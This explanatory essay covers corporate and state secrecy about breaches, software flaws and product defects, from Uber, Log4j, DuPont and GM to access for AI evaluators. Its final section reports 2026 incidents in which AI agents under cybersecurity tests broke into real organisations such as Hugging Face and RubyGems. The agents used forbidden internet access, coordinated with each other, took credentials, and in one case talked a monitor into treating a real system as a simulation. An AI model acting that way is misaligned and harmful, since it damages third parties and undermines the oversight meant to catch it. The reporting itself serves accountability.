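Companies withheld about a quarter of the attacks that they did not call immaterial (47 of 190). The true share is probably higher, since the sample excludes successful cover-ups. In their petition against the SEC rule, the banking associations argue that the older, general duty to disclose material events is enough, but these 47 companies withheld attacks while that duty was in force.

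Precise reporting duties also seem to change behaviour inside companies. In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers tended to trade their company's shares on knowledge of an undisclosed attack when disclosure depended more on their own judgment. They were less likely to do so when state law clearly required them to report the attack.

### How Uber hid a breach for a year

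In November 2016 two hackers told the ride-hailing company Uber that they had copied its data. They had names and contact details for 57 million passengers and drivers, and the licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. Uber was already under investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, over an earlier breach. Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the FTC under oath ten days before the hackers made contact.

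Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for finding and reporting flaws. The hackers signed agreements that bound them to secrecy and falsely stated that they had taken no data. A mine owner who pays a bereaved family to say that a man died of a stomach illness is doing much the same, except that Uber paid the hackers, and its 57 million victims did not know about the breach.

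The breach became public in November 2017, after a new chief executive had taken over and Uber had investigated its security team. Because Uber had kept the breach quiet, LinkedIn had no warning when the same hackers tried to extort money from it over data from its training site, Lynda.com, a few weeks after they approached Uber.

Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with all fifty states and the District of Columbia. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. His lawyers had argued that Uber's legal department was responsible for deciding whether to disclose the breach.

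The case may be a narrower warning to other security chiefs than it appears. The obstruction charge depended on an investigation that happened to be under way when the hackers wrote. The SEC's four-day rule did not yet exist, and it would not have covered Uber anyway, because the company was private until 2019.

### China's 48-hour rule

China regulates the discovery of software flaws as well as breaches. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness that an intruder could use, and somebody who finds one early can fix it before any breach occurs. Under a rule in force since 1 September 2021, companies that supply network products in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. (Separate rules govern the reporting of incidents, including some that involve AI.)

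The rule also restricts what researchers may publish. They must generally wait until the supplier has a fix, unless the supplier and the authorities agree to earlier publication. They may not exaggerate the danger, release tools for exploiting the flaw, or give details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's supplier.

Researchers outside China also usually wait for a fix before publishing. Google's Project Zero, for example, gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes even if the company has done nothing. The threat of publication puts pressure on slow companies, and the Chinese rule largely removes that threat.

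The best-known penalty connected with the new system went to a company that had followed normal international practice. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately warned the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free logging program that developers had built into a vast number of products. An attacker could take over many of those products by getting them to record a single line of text. Apache's volunteers prepared a fix, and the flaw became public on 9 December. The Chinese ministry said it had learned of the flaw that day, from another organisation.

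Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. The company said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was. It was unclear whether the 48-hour duty applied, because Apache supplied Log4j and the rule only encourages finders other than the supplier to report. The penalty was mild, but it gave Chinese security teams a reason to report future flaws to the ministry.

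If the engineer had told the ministry on the first day, China's government would have known about one of the decade's most dangerous flaws two weeks before the public did. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which reviewed the Log4j affair in 2022, warned that the rule could give China's government access to serious flaws before they were fixed.

There is some evidence that Chinese agencies use such access. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the ministry shares reports with other bodies, including one connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained why Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws. That is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the rule caused the increase.

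Older data suggests more directly that the intelligence service delayed warnings to the public. The service runs a national vulnerability database, which the security company Recorded Future compared with its American equivalent in 2017. The Chinese database was generally faster, listing flaws an average of 13 days after their first disclosure, compared with 33 for the American one. But it was often unusually slow to list flaws that hackers were likely to use. It listed one in Microsoft Office nearly two months after the American database did, and in the meantime a group with suspected links to China used the flaw against targets in Russia and Belarus.

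Recorded Future checked again in 2018 and found that the database's operators had changed the original publication dates for 267 of 268 suspiciously late entries, which hid the delays. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for the backdating, though a backlog could explain some of the late entries.

### The leak from the Shanghai police

On 30 June 2022 an anonymous user of a hacking forum offered to sell, for 10 bitcoin (then about $200,000), what they said were police records on a billion Chinese citizens. A free sample of 750,000 entries included names, addresses, identity numbers and summaries of police cases. Reporters from American newspapers called people in the sample, and several confirmed details that few outside the police could have known. Security researchers concluded that a way into the database had been open to the internet, without a password, for more than a year.

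Within days, censors on the social media sites Weibo and WeChat were blocking posts and search terms about the leak. The Shanghai authorities did not publicly confirm it. Yet China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires organisations, including government bodies, to notify the authorities and the people affected when data leaks, unless they have effectively prevented any harm.

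Chinese citizens, then, had a legal right to notice broadly similar to Europeans', but in practice they depended on a criminal's advertisement and foreign newspapers to learn of the breach. Censors made both hard to discuss. Nobody outside the government has been able to establish how many of the billion records were real. A police force that loses data has an advantage over a hotel chain because it belongs to the same state that censors the news and enforces the privacy law.

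### The flaws that democracies keep

Intelligence agencies in democracies also keep flaws secret so that they can use them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used an attack tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The March fix protected computers from this attack, but many owners had not installed it.

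The American government decides which flaws to keep secret through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which informs the other agencies. Those with an interest have five business days to respond. A board with members from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and the CIA, then weighs how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do and how valuable the flaw is for espionage. If the members can't agree, they vote. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the supplier within seven business days. Otherwise, the board reviews the decision every year. The process has a large exception for flaws the government obtained under a confidentiality agreement, for example from a contractor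 who sells them.

Whether it is reasonable to keep a flaw secret depends partly on how soon somebody else will find it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 such flaws and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of them each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using different data, estimated 15 to 20 percent. Over five years, roughly as long as the NSA used EternalBlue, an annual rate of 5.7 percent gives a 25 percent chance that somebody else finds the flaw, and a rate of 15 percent gives a 56 percent chance. Neither estimate includes the risk that somebody steals the tool, as happened with EternalBlue.

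The EU has moved some way towards compulsory reporting of flaws. From 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to tell a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency about a flaw in their products that attackers are already using. The deadline is shorter than China's, but the rule covers far fewer flaws. During negotiations over the law, dozens of security experts warned that it would give governments a list of unfixed flaws, which their own spies could use or hackers could steal.

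American and European researchers may still publish flaws they find themselves, so their governments cannot keep those flaws secret by doing nothing. A Chinese researcher who published a flaw before a fix was ready would risk punishment. But when only a government agency knows about a flaw, citizens of a democracy have little more information than anyone else. The American government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws through its process in 2023, including ten that it had kept secret in earlier years. It did not publish how many it was still keeping secret.

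## How do companies and security agencies in democracies keep failures secret?

Companies and security agencies in democracies can often keep a failure secret for years without breaking the law. Their six main legal tools are trade-secret claims, non-disclosure agreements, sealed settlements, lawyer-client privilege, exemptions from public-records laws, and classification. All six have legitimate uses, such as protecting a company's designs or an army's plans, but each can also hide a failure.

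### How each legal tool works

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Companies mostly use trade-secret law to protect formulas and designs, but it can also cover a toxicity study or the logs of a failed AI training run, if a competitor could learn from them. A 2016 American law prevents companies from winning trade-secret damages from someone who confidentially gives the information to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law, but it doesn't protect someone who gives it to a newspaper.

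A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which an employee promises silence, usually in return for a job or severance pay. Courts generally won't enforce one against a person who reports a crime to the authorities, but the threat of a lawsuit can still deter people who can't afford a lawyer, and it can deter the press too. In 1995 Jeffrey Wigand, a former research chief at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, gave CBS an interview about the company's handling of nicotine. CBS's lawyers feared that the company would sue CBS for encouraging him to break his agreement. CBS didn't show the full interview until February 1996, after The Wall Street Journal had printed testimony he had given in a lawsuit.

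People who sue a company can force it to hand over internal documents. But judges often order both sides to keep those documents confidential, and the company can then pay a settlement that requires the victim to stay silent too. Reuters found in 2019 that federal judges had sealed evidence about public health or safety in about half of the 115 largest groups of defective-product lawsuits over two decades.

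Lawyer-client privilege protects what a company and its lawyers tell each other when the company seeks legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court ruled that the privilege can cover lawyers' interviews with ordinary employees during an internal inquiry. The privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a victim's lawyer may still ask an engineer under oath what happened, but the lawyer has to know which engineer to ask.

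The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from American federal agencies. It does not apply to companies, so the public can see a company's documents this way only if an agency holds copies, and the agency may withhold confidential commercial information. Courts used to ask whether releasing the information would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019, and agencies can now generally withhold commercial information that the company itself keeps private.

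Classification protects information whose release could damage national security. The American executive order on classification forbids officials to use it to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can hardly check why something was classified when they aren't allowed to see it. In 1948 an Air Force bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia and killed nine people. Three widows sued, and the Air Force refused to give the court its accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953 without reading the report. One victim's daughter found a declassified copy in 2000. It described an engine fire and heat shields that the Air Force had failed to install, and it contained little about the secret equipment.

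### DuPont's chemical in the tap water

The chemical company DuPont kept contamination secret for years because nobody outside the company knew what to test for. From 1951 it used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1961 its toxicologists linked PFOA to enlarged livers in animals, a finding that stayed out of public view for about 40 years. In 1981 the company learned that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, and by 1984 it had found PFOA in local tap water. A local water company told its customers about the chemical only in late 2000, about 16 years after DuPont found it in the water, and added that DuPont considered the level safe.

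The secret came out because Wilbur Tennant's cattle, kept beside a creek that ran from a DuPont landfill, were dying. According to Nathaniel Rich's 2016 account in The New York Times Magazine, Parkersburg's lawyers were reluctant to sue one of the town's main employers. In 1998 Tennant turned to Rob Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer who usually defended chemical companies. A team of vets chosen by DuPont and the EPA blamed Tennant for looking after his animals badly.

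Bilott then noticed an unfamiliar chemical in a letter from DuPont to the EPA and asked for everything the company had on it. DuPont refused, a court ordered it to comply, and he received more than 110,000 pages. In March 2001 he sent regulators a 972-page summary of his findings. DuPont asked a court to stop him from giving the information to the government, and the court refused. The Tennants settled for an undisclosed sum. If they had accepted a confidential settlement two years earlier, DuPont might never have had to hand over the documents.

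About 70,000 people had been drinking contaminated water. DuPont agreed in 2004 to fund a scientific panel, which by 2012 had found a probable link between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,500 lawsuits. No one can say exactly how many illnesses PFOA caused, because people also get these diseases without it.

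DuPont had a legal duty to tell the EPA about evidence of substantial risk, and the agency accused it of withholding the findings about the pregnant worker and the water. In 2005 DuPont settled for $16.5 million, which Rich puts at less than 2 percent of its profits from PFOA that year. Polluting eventually cost the company about a billion dollars, but *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), by Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, uses DuPont's internal documents to argue that the decision had been rational, because detection seemed unlikely and any penalty was far off.

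### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors concealed its faulty ignition switch partly because it did not understand the fault. In 2002 an engineer approved the switch for small cars although it turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move it out of position, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags.

GM knew about the stalling when it launched the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004. Some reporters knew too, and in June 2005 a reviewer for The New York Times described a stall. But nobody had publicly connected the stalling with the airbags, and GM treated it as an inconvenience. The company suggested that drivers take heavy items off their key rings, and rejected a better fix partly because of its cost.

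In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, which confused GM's investigators for years. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper linked the switch to airbags that had failed to open in a fatal crash. The federal safety regulator had his report and GM had a copy in its legal files, but neither acted on it.

Brooke Melton, a nurse, died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010. Her parents sued GM, and their engineering expert bought a replacement switch, compared it with hers and proved that GM had changed the design. GM settled confidentially with the family for $5 million in September 2013. In February 2014 it began a recall that grew to about 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

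About nine years passed between the first reported stalls and the recall. GM admitted to deliberately concealing the defect for only part of that time. In a 2015 agreement with prosecutors, it acknowledged that it had known since about the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, and that it had waited about 20 months to tell a regulator, although the law required it to do so within five working days. GM paid $900 million, and prosecutors charged no individual.

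GM's fear of lawsuits had made the fault harder to find even inside the company. A 2008 training presentation advised employees to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Some employees told the law firm GM hired to investigate that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. Another said he had hesitated to press safety problems after seeing his predecessor pushed out for doing so. GM published the law firm's findings, but a judge let it withhold the interview notes as privileged.

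Lawsuits worked in both cases because courts could compel people to produce documents and answer questions. They took years because somebody first had to suffer harm, suspect the right cause and find a lawyer willing to take on a large company. Insiders contributed mostly through what they had written or said under oath. At the Japanese power company TEPCO, an insider wrote directly to the regulator, but the public still waited two years. Reporters could tell the whole story once court documents gave them evidence, but the Times had earlier printed half of GM's secret without knowing its importance.

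### The same tools at AI companies

The founder of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, originally hoped that companies would contribute their own cases. Few have, and McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes this to fear of liability, which also leads firms to hide forensic findings after cyberattacks. The organisations that understand AI failures best are therefore the most reluctant to document them. Companies have reason to fear liability, since in March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages for social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending.

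McGregor notes that many companies collect user complaints and bug reports without describing them as incidents or harms. He advises companies to have their in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That would probably make each company's own products safer. But if the lawyers' involvement makes the account of a failure legally privileged, a competitor whose model has the same weakness won't learn from it. GM's list of words to avoid followed similar legal reasoning.

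AI companies also use non-disclosure agreements. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. After the story came out, OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

Two years later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over confidentiality. On 1 October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that, according to the company, an investigation had confirmed that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

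The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI published a letter giving their side. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Korbak wrote on X that he had heard he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job and that he had been given no further details. Balesni, who had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and did not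 say exactly what the three had done.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the messages that would settle the question are confidential too. Both accounts could be true, if a researcher broke a rule while trying to help an evaluator. In either case, the researchers' fear that the dismissals will discourage others is plausible, because OpenAI's staff now have some reason to worry that contact with an outside evaluator could get them fired, and they have little public guidance on what contact is allowed.

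### Who may publish what outside evaluators find

Outside evaluators could provide information that companies don't volunteer. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues in Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) that the safety tests companies publish may not reflect how they use their models internally, sometimes with safeguards switched off. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators limited access, on terms that let the companies keep some control over what the public reads.

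Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offered METR the most. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised METR employee-like access and said that METR would publish its risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR put six people in Anthropic's offices, but Anthropic kept the power to require redactions.

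METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and had the right to tell readers when a finding depended on information they could not see.

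METR also published a disagreement with its host under the same terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The redactions did not suppress this unwelcome judgment, but they left readers unable to check most of the evidence for it.

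OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Access is brief. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it worked under.

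OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. Because the access is voluntary, OpenAI can presumably also withdraw it.

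The right to disclose redactions is an improvement on the older legal tools. A victim who signs a sealed settlement usually can't reveal what the company has hidden, and often can't reveal the settlement amount. METR's readers at least know that evidence is missing and why Anthropic removed it.

### The NSA and AI research on encryption

A developer whose AI model finds a weakness in encryption knows of a danger to everyone who uses that encryption, even though the model hasn't failed. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The talks began in the summer of 2026 and stayed secret for months.

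The NSA, which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, asked the companies to pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that all three paused. It also says the NSA was considering further restrictions, including requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive work and having the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

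The public learned of the weaknesses in stages. On 2 December the government announced that AI had helped reveal problems in some encryption, and urged a faster move to newer standards. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that they had consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and their statement does not mention a pause.

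There is a good case for keeping the methods secret for a while, because companies and public bodies need time to replace vulnerable systems and publishing the methods would help criminals immediately. According to VandeHei, officials also feared that China could steal the work. Altman argued on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such findings, given its strong interest in encryption.

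Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer who co-founded an encryption company, accepts caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people trust encryption because it has survived repeated attacks, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Geo News, expects foreign companies to do whatever research Americans cannot.

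An older case suggests that this kind of secrecy can protect some users while leaving others exposed. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing an American encryption standard discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the standard against it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the technique secret. Academics rediscovered it about 16 years later. The American standard had protected its users throughout that time, but the designers of FEAL, a Japanese cipher of the 1980s, had not known about the attack, and their cipher was vulnerable to it.

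Secrecy would probably gain much less time now. Geo News cites estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards by the end of June 2027, almost seven months after their statement. If the 90-day estimate is right and applies to cryptography, a Chinese developer could find the same weaknesses before even these two companies are ready. That is a strong reason to warn people early, as the government did, but a weaker reason to publish the methods. It also counts against a long pause, because researchers who aren't looking for weaknesses can't warn anyone about the next one.

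The NSA's involvement may go well beyond encryption. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, officials have judged some models too dangerous to release and have not told the public which ones or why.

### Is corporate secrecy as bad as state secrecy?

DuPont's silence about the water lasted longer than the Soviet Union's false story about anthrax at Sverdlovsk. For the people nearby it made little difference, at first, whether a company or a government was hiding the danger. The difference lies in what they and others could do about it:

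| | A company's secret | A classified secret |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Can tell a regulator; risks dismissal or a lawsuit for telling the press | Can use approved internal channels or tell certain members of Congress; risks prison for telling the press |
| Victim | Can sue and demand documents | Can sue, but the government may persuade a judge to exclude the evidence or end the case |
| Reporter | Can publish, but may face a lawsuit | Can usually publish in the United States, but the source may go to prison |

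The table describes American law. In Britain, the government can also prosecute a reporter for publishing some official secrets. An authoritarian government may punish all three people whether the secret belongs to a company or to the state. At Tianjin, Chinese police arrested relatives who came to mourn dead firefighters. By contrast, Wilbur Tennant could sue DuPont, and the three researchers could publicly contradict OpenAI.

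However, a company can sometimes keep a secret longer than a government can. Governments keep archives and eventually open many of them. Britain released its report on the Windscale fire after 30 years, and under American rules, classified documents are declassified after 25 years, with exceptions. A company has no general duty ever to open its files, and it may destroy many of them unless a law or lawsuit requires it to keep them.

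The NSA's proposals would combine the two kinds of secrecy. Today, an AI researcher who described an encryption weakness without permission would mainly risk losing their job. If the researcher held a clearance and the government had classified the finding, describing it could lead to prison. Geo News also reports that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

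## How did the AI failures of 2026 become known?

In 2026, AI models in training or under test at several developers reached the computer systems of real organisations that had no part in the work. The developers had the best records of what happened, but the first public account came from a victim.

### Hugging Face published before OpenAI knew

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced a breach. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent first tried to break into one of the company's internal software services on 8 May, after receiving a task it could not complete. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there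 was no need to stop it.

The agents then overloaded the service, which failed on 4 July. The next day investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about, told the service's maker about the flaw and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate that the agents were communicating with one another. One team had seen this in May and responders had come across it again in June, but the information did not reach those who could have acted on it.

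Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the announcement in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). The company said that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, that it did not know which model powered them, and that it had informed law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked them. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run themselves, which a less skilled victim might not have been able to do.

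OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own research systems, but nobody connected this with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

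The victim therefore published first. OpenAI, the developer, made the connection four days later and went public the next day, far sooner than Uber, which hid its breach for a year. But by then OpenAI's staff had known for eight weeks that agents were getting onto the internet without permission.

OpenAI might have learned of the attack privately, without Hugging Face's announcement, because its investigators would presumably have contacted Hugging Face about the credentials anyway. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would then have told the public. By 20 July, Hugging Face had made its announcement and gone to law enforcement, and it had evidence that pointed to OpenAI. Exposure was close to certain, so even an unscrupulous company would have had little reason to hide the incident.

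### The missed warnings came out last

The public learned the details over the next five weeks. On 28 July Hugging Face released a long technical account of the attack. OpenAI had already said that its models were only trying to solve their test, and Fortune (2026) noted that Hugging Face's account supplied the evidence for this. On 5 August OpenAI gave a last-minute talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and traced the agents' behaviour back to May. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the events in that talk, but includes neither the team's observation in late May nor the alert on 27 June.

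OpenAI disclosed both in its report of 26 August and acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026) reported the missed warnings under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both missed warnings fall outside those dates, so the public has had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of why people who had seen the problem did not stop the tests. Prosecutors may eventually learn more. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI that week, and that other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its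 documents.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It told its testing partner on 27 July, notified the victims it could reach, and published on 30 July.

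Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. In one of the three incidents, a public software library's automatic defences had removed a harmful file after about an hour, apparently without anyone tracing it to Anthropic. These organisations could not have done what Hugging Face did, because they did not know they had anything to announce. The evidence was in Anthropic's files, which nobody had read closely enough until July.

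Anthropic also missed a case in its first search. In August, while gathering records for METR's planned investigation of the three incidents, the company found more tests that had been connected to the internet, including a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic announced it on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine, about eight months after it happened.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search, first scanning about 481 million records for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, roughly 2 percent. Claude, the company's own model, reviewed the flagged records and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

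This is only partly reassuring. Anthropic also tested new monitoring tools on the incidents, and one type would have missed the most worrying of the four because it accepted the model's written argument that it was in a simulation. The wider search did catch that incident, but findings from an AI reviewer that a model can mislead are weak evidence that nothing else happened. Less severe cases may also remain. On 9 October Anthropic published an account of agents' activity on unnamed websites. The New York Times, quoted in Willison's *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (2026), learned from two sources that agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website.

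In July, Anthropic described the incidents as mainly an operational failure, in which models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of an exercise. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and partly blamed its hurry to disclose. It now thought that the models had been reckless and biased towards dismissing evidence that the systems were real. If companies report within days, some of their first reports will probably be wrong, so it matters whether they correct them in public, as Anthropic did.

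### A British government tester

The next case came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models made by private developers. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour. They found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, over about three days. They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

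Members of the public had already noticed part of this. A volunteer who maintained open-source software refused harmful code from one of the agents, and another person publicly warned that it was malicious. Neither could have known that it came from a government laboratory.

AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had first told GitHub, the website where much of the activity took place. AISI said it had relied on general security monitoring rather than tools built to watch the tests, and was checking past tests for similar behaviour. A British public body had disclosed failures of two American companies' models, but it was also reporting its own accident, and it had given the agents internet access on purpose. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a government would be as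 open about something it discovered in a company's laboratory.

### Meta and Google answered reporters

The public first learned of Meta's case from the press, through The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the story on 5 August and blamed a mistake by Irregular, a company that Meta used for testing, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Simon and Huo, 2026) called the statement very brief and vague. Meta did not name the victim, but told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective after investigating. When it confirmed the breach, Meta did not say who had first noticed it or when.

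Google took longer to disclose that its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies in May, again during a test run by Irregular. According to Willison's list, Google knew about this in July but said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal approached it in September. The newspaper published its story on 18 September, and Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google confirmed it.

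Google's explanation was that its models had done no harm and had stopped as soon as they determined they were inside a real company. This is a serious argument, but Google could have made it in a public announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just published accounts of models that went further, and researchers would have liked to know why Gemini stopped. Other developers can learn from a failure that hurts nobody, but Google seems to have judged the case mainly by how much harm it did.

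The contractor Irregular ran the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, in Meta's and Google's, and in a further OpenAI case that OpenAI disclosed in August, so it was in a position to learn about failures at four rival developers. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular may then have checked its work for other clients, which would fit with Google learning of its case that month. In Japan, the reactor contractor GE likewise told TEPCO about suspect inspections that TEPCO had not disclosed. A client can still keep such a warning from the public.

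### A victim that could not name its attacker

RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, noticed an attack as it happened. On 12 May, a member of its security team announced that RubyGems was dealing with hundreds of malicious uploads and had stopped accepting new accounts. The attack looked like an ordinary criminal one, so the announcement did not lead anyone to search their records for misbehaving AI agents.

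Four months later, on 11 September, three independent researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). They worked mainly from the uploaded files, which anyone could download. Many of the files had "oai" in their names or author details. The agents also appeared to be doing the same kind of web research as others that had been leaving messages on little-used public wikis. Kitts and colleagues had helped uncover that case a week earlier, and OpenAI had confirmed it.

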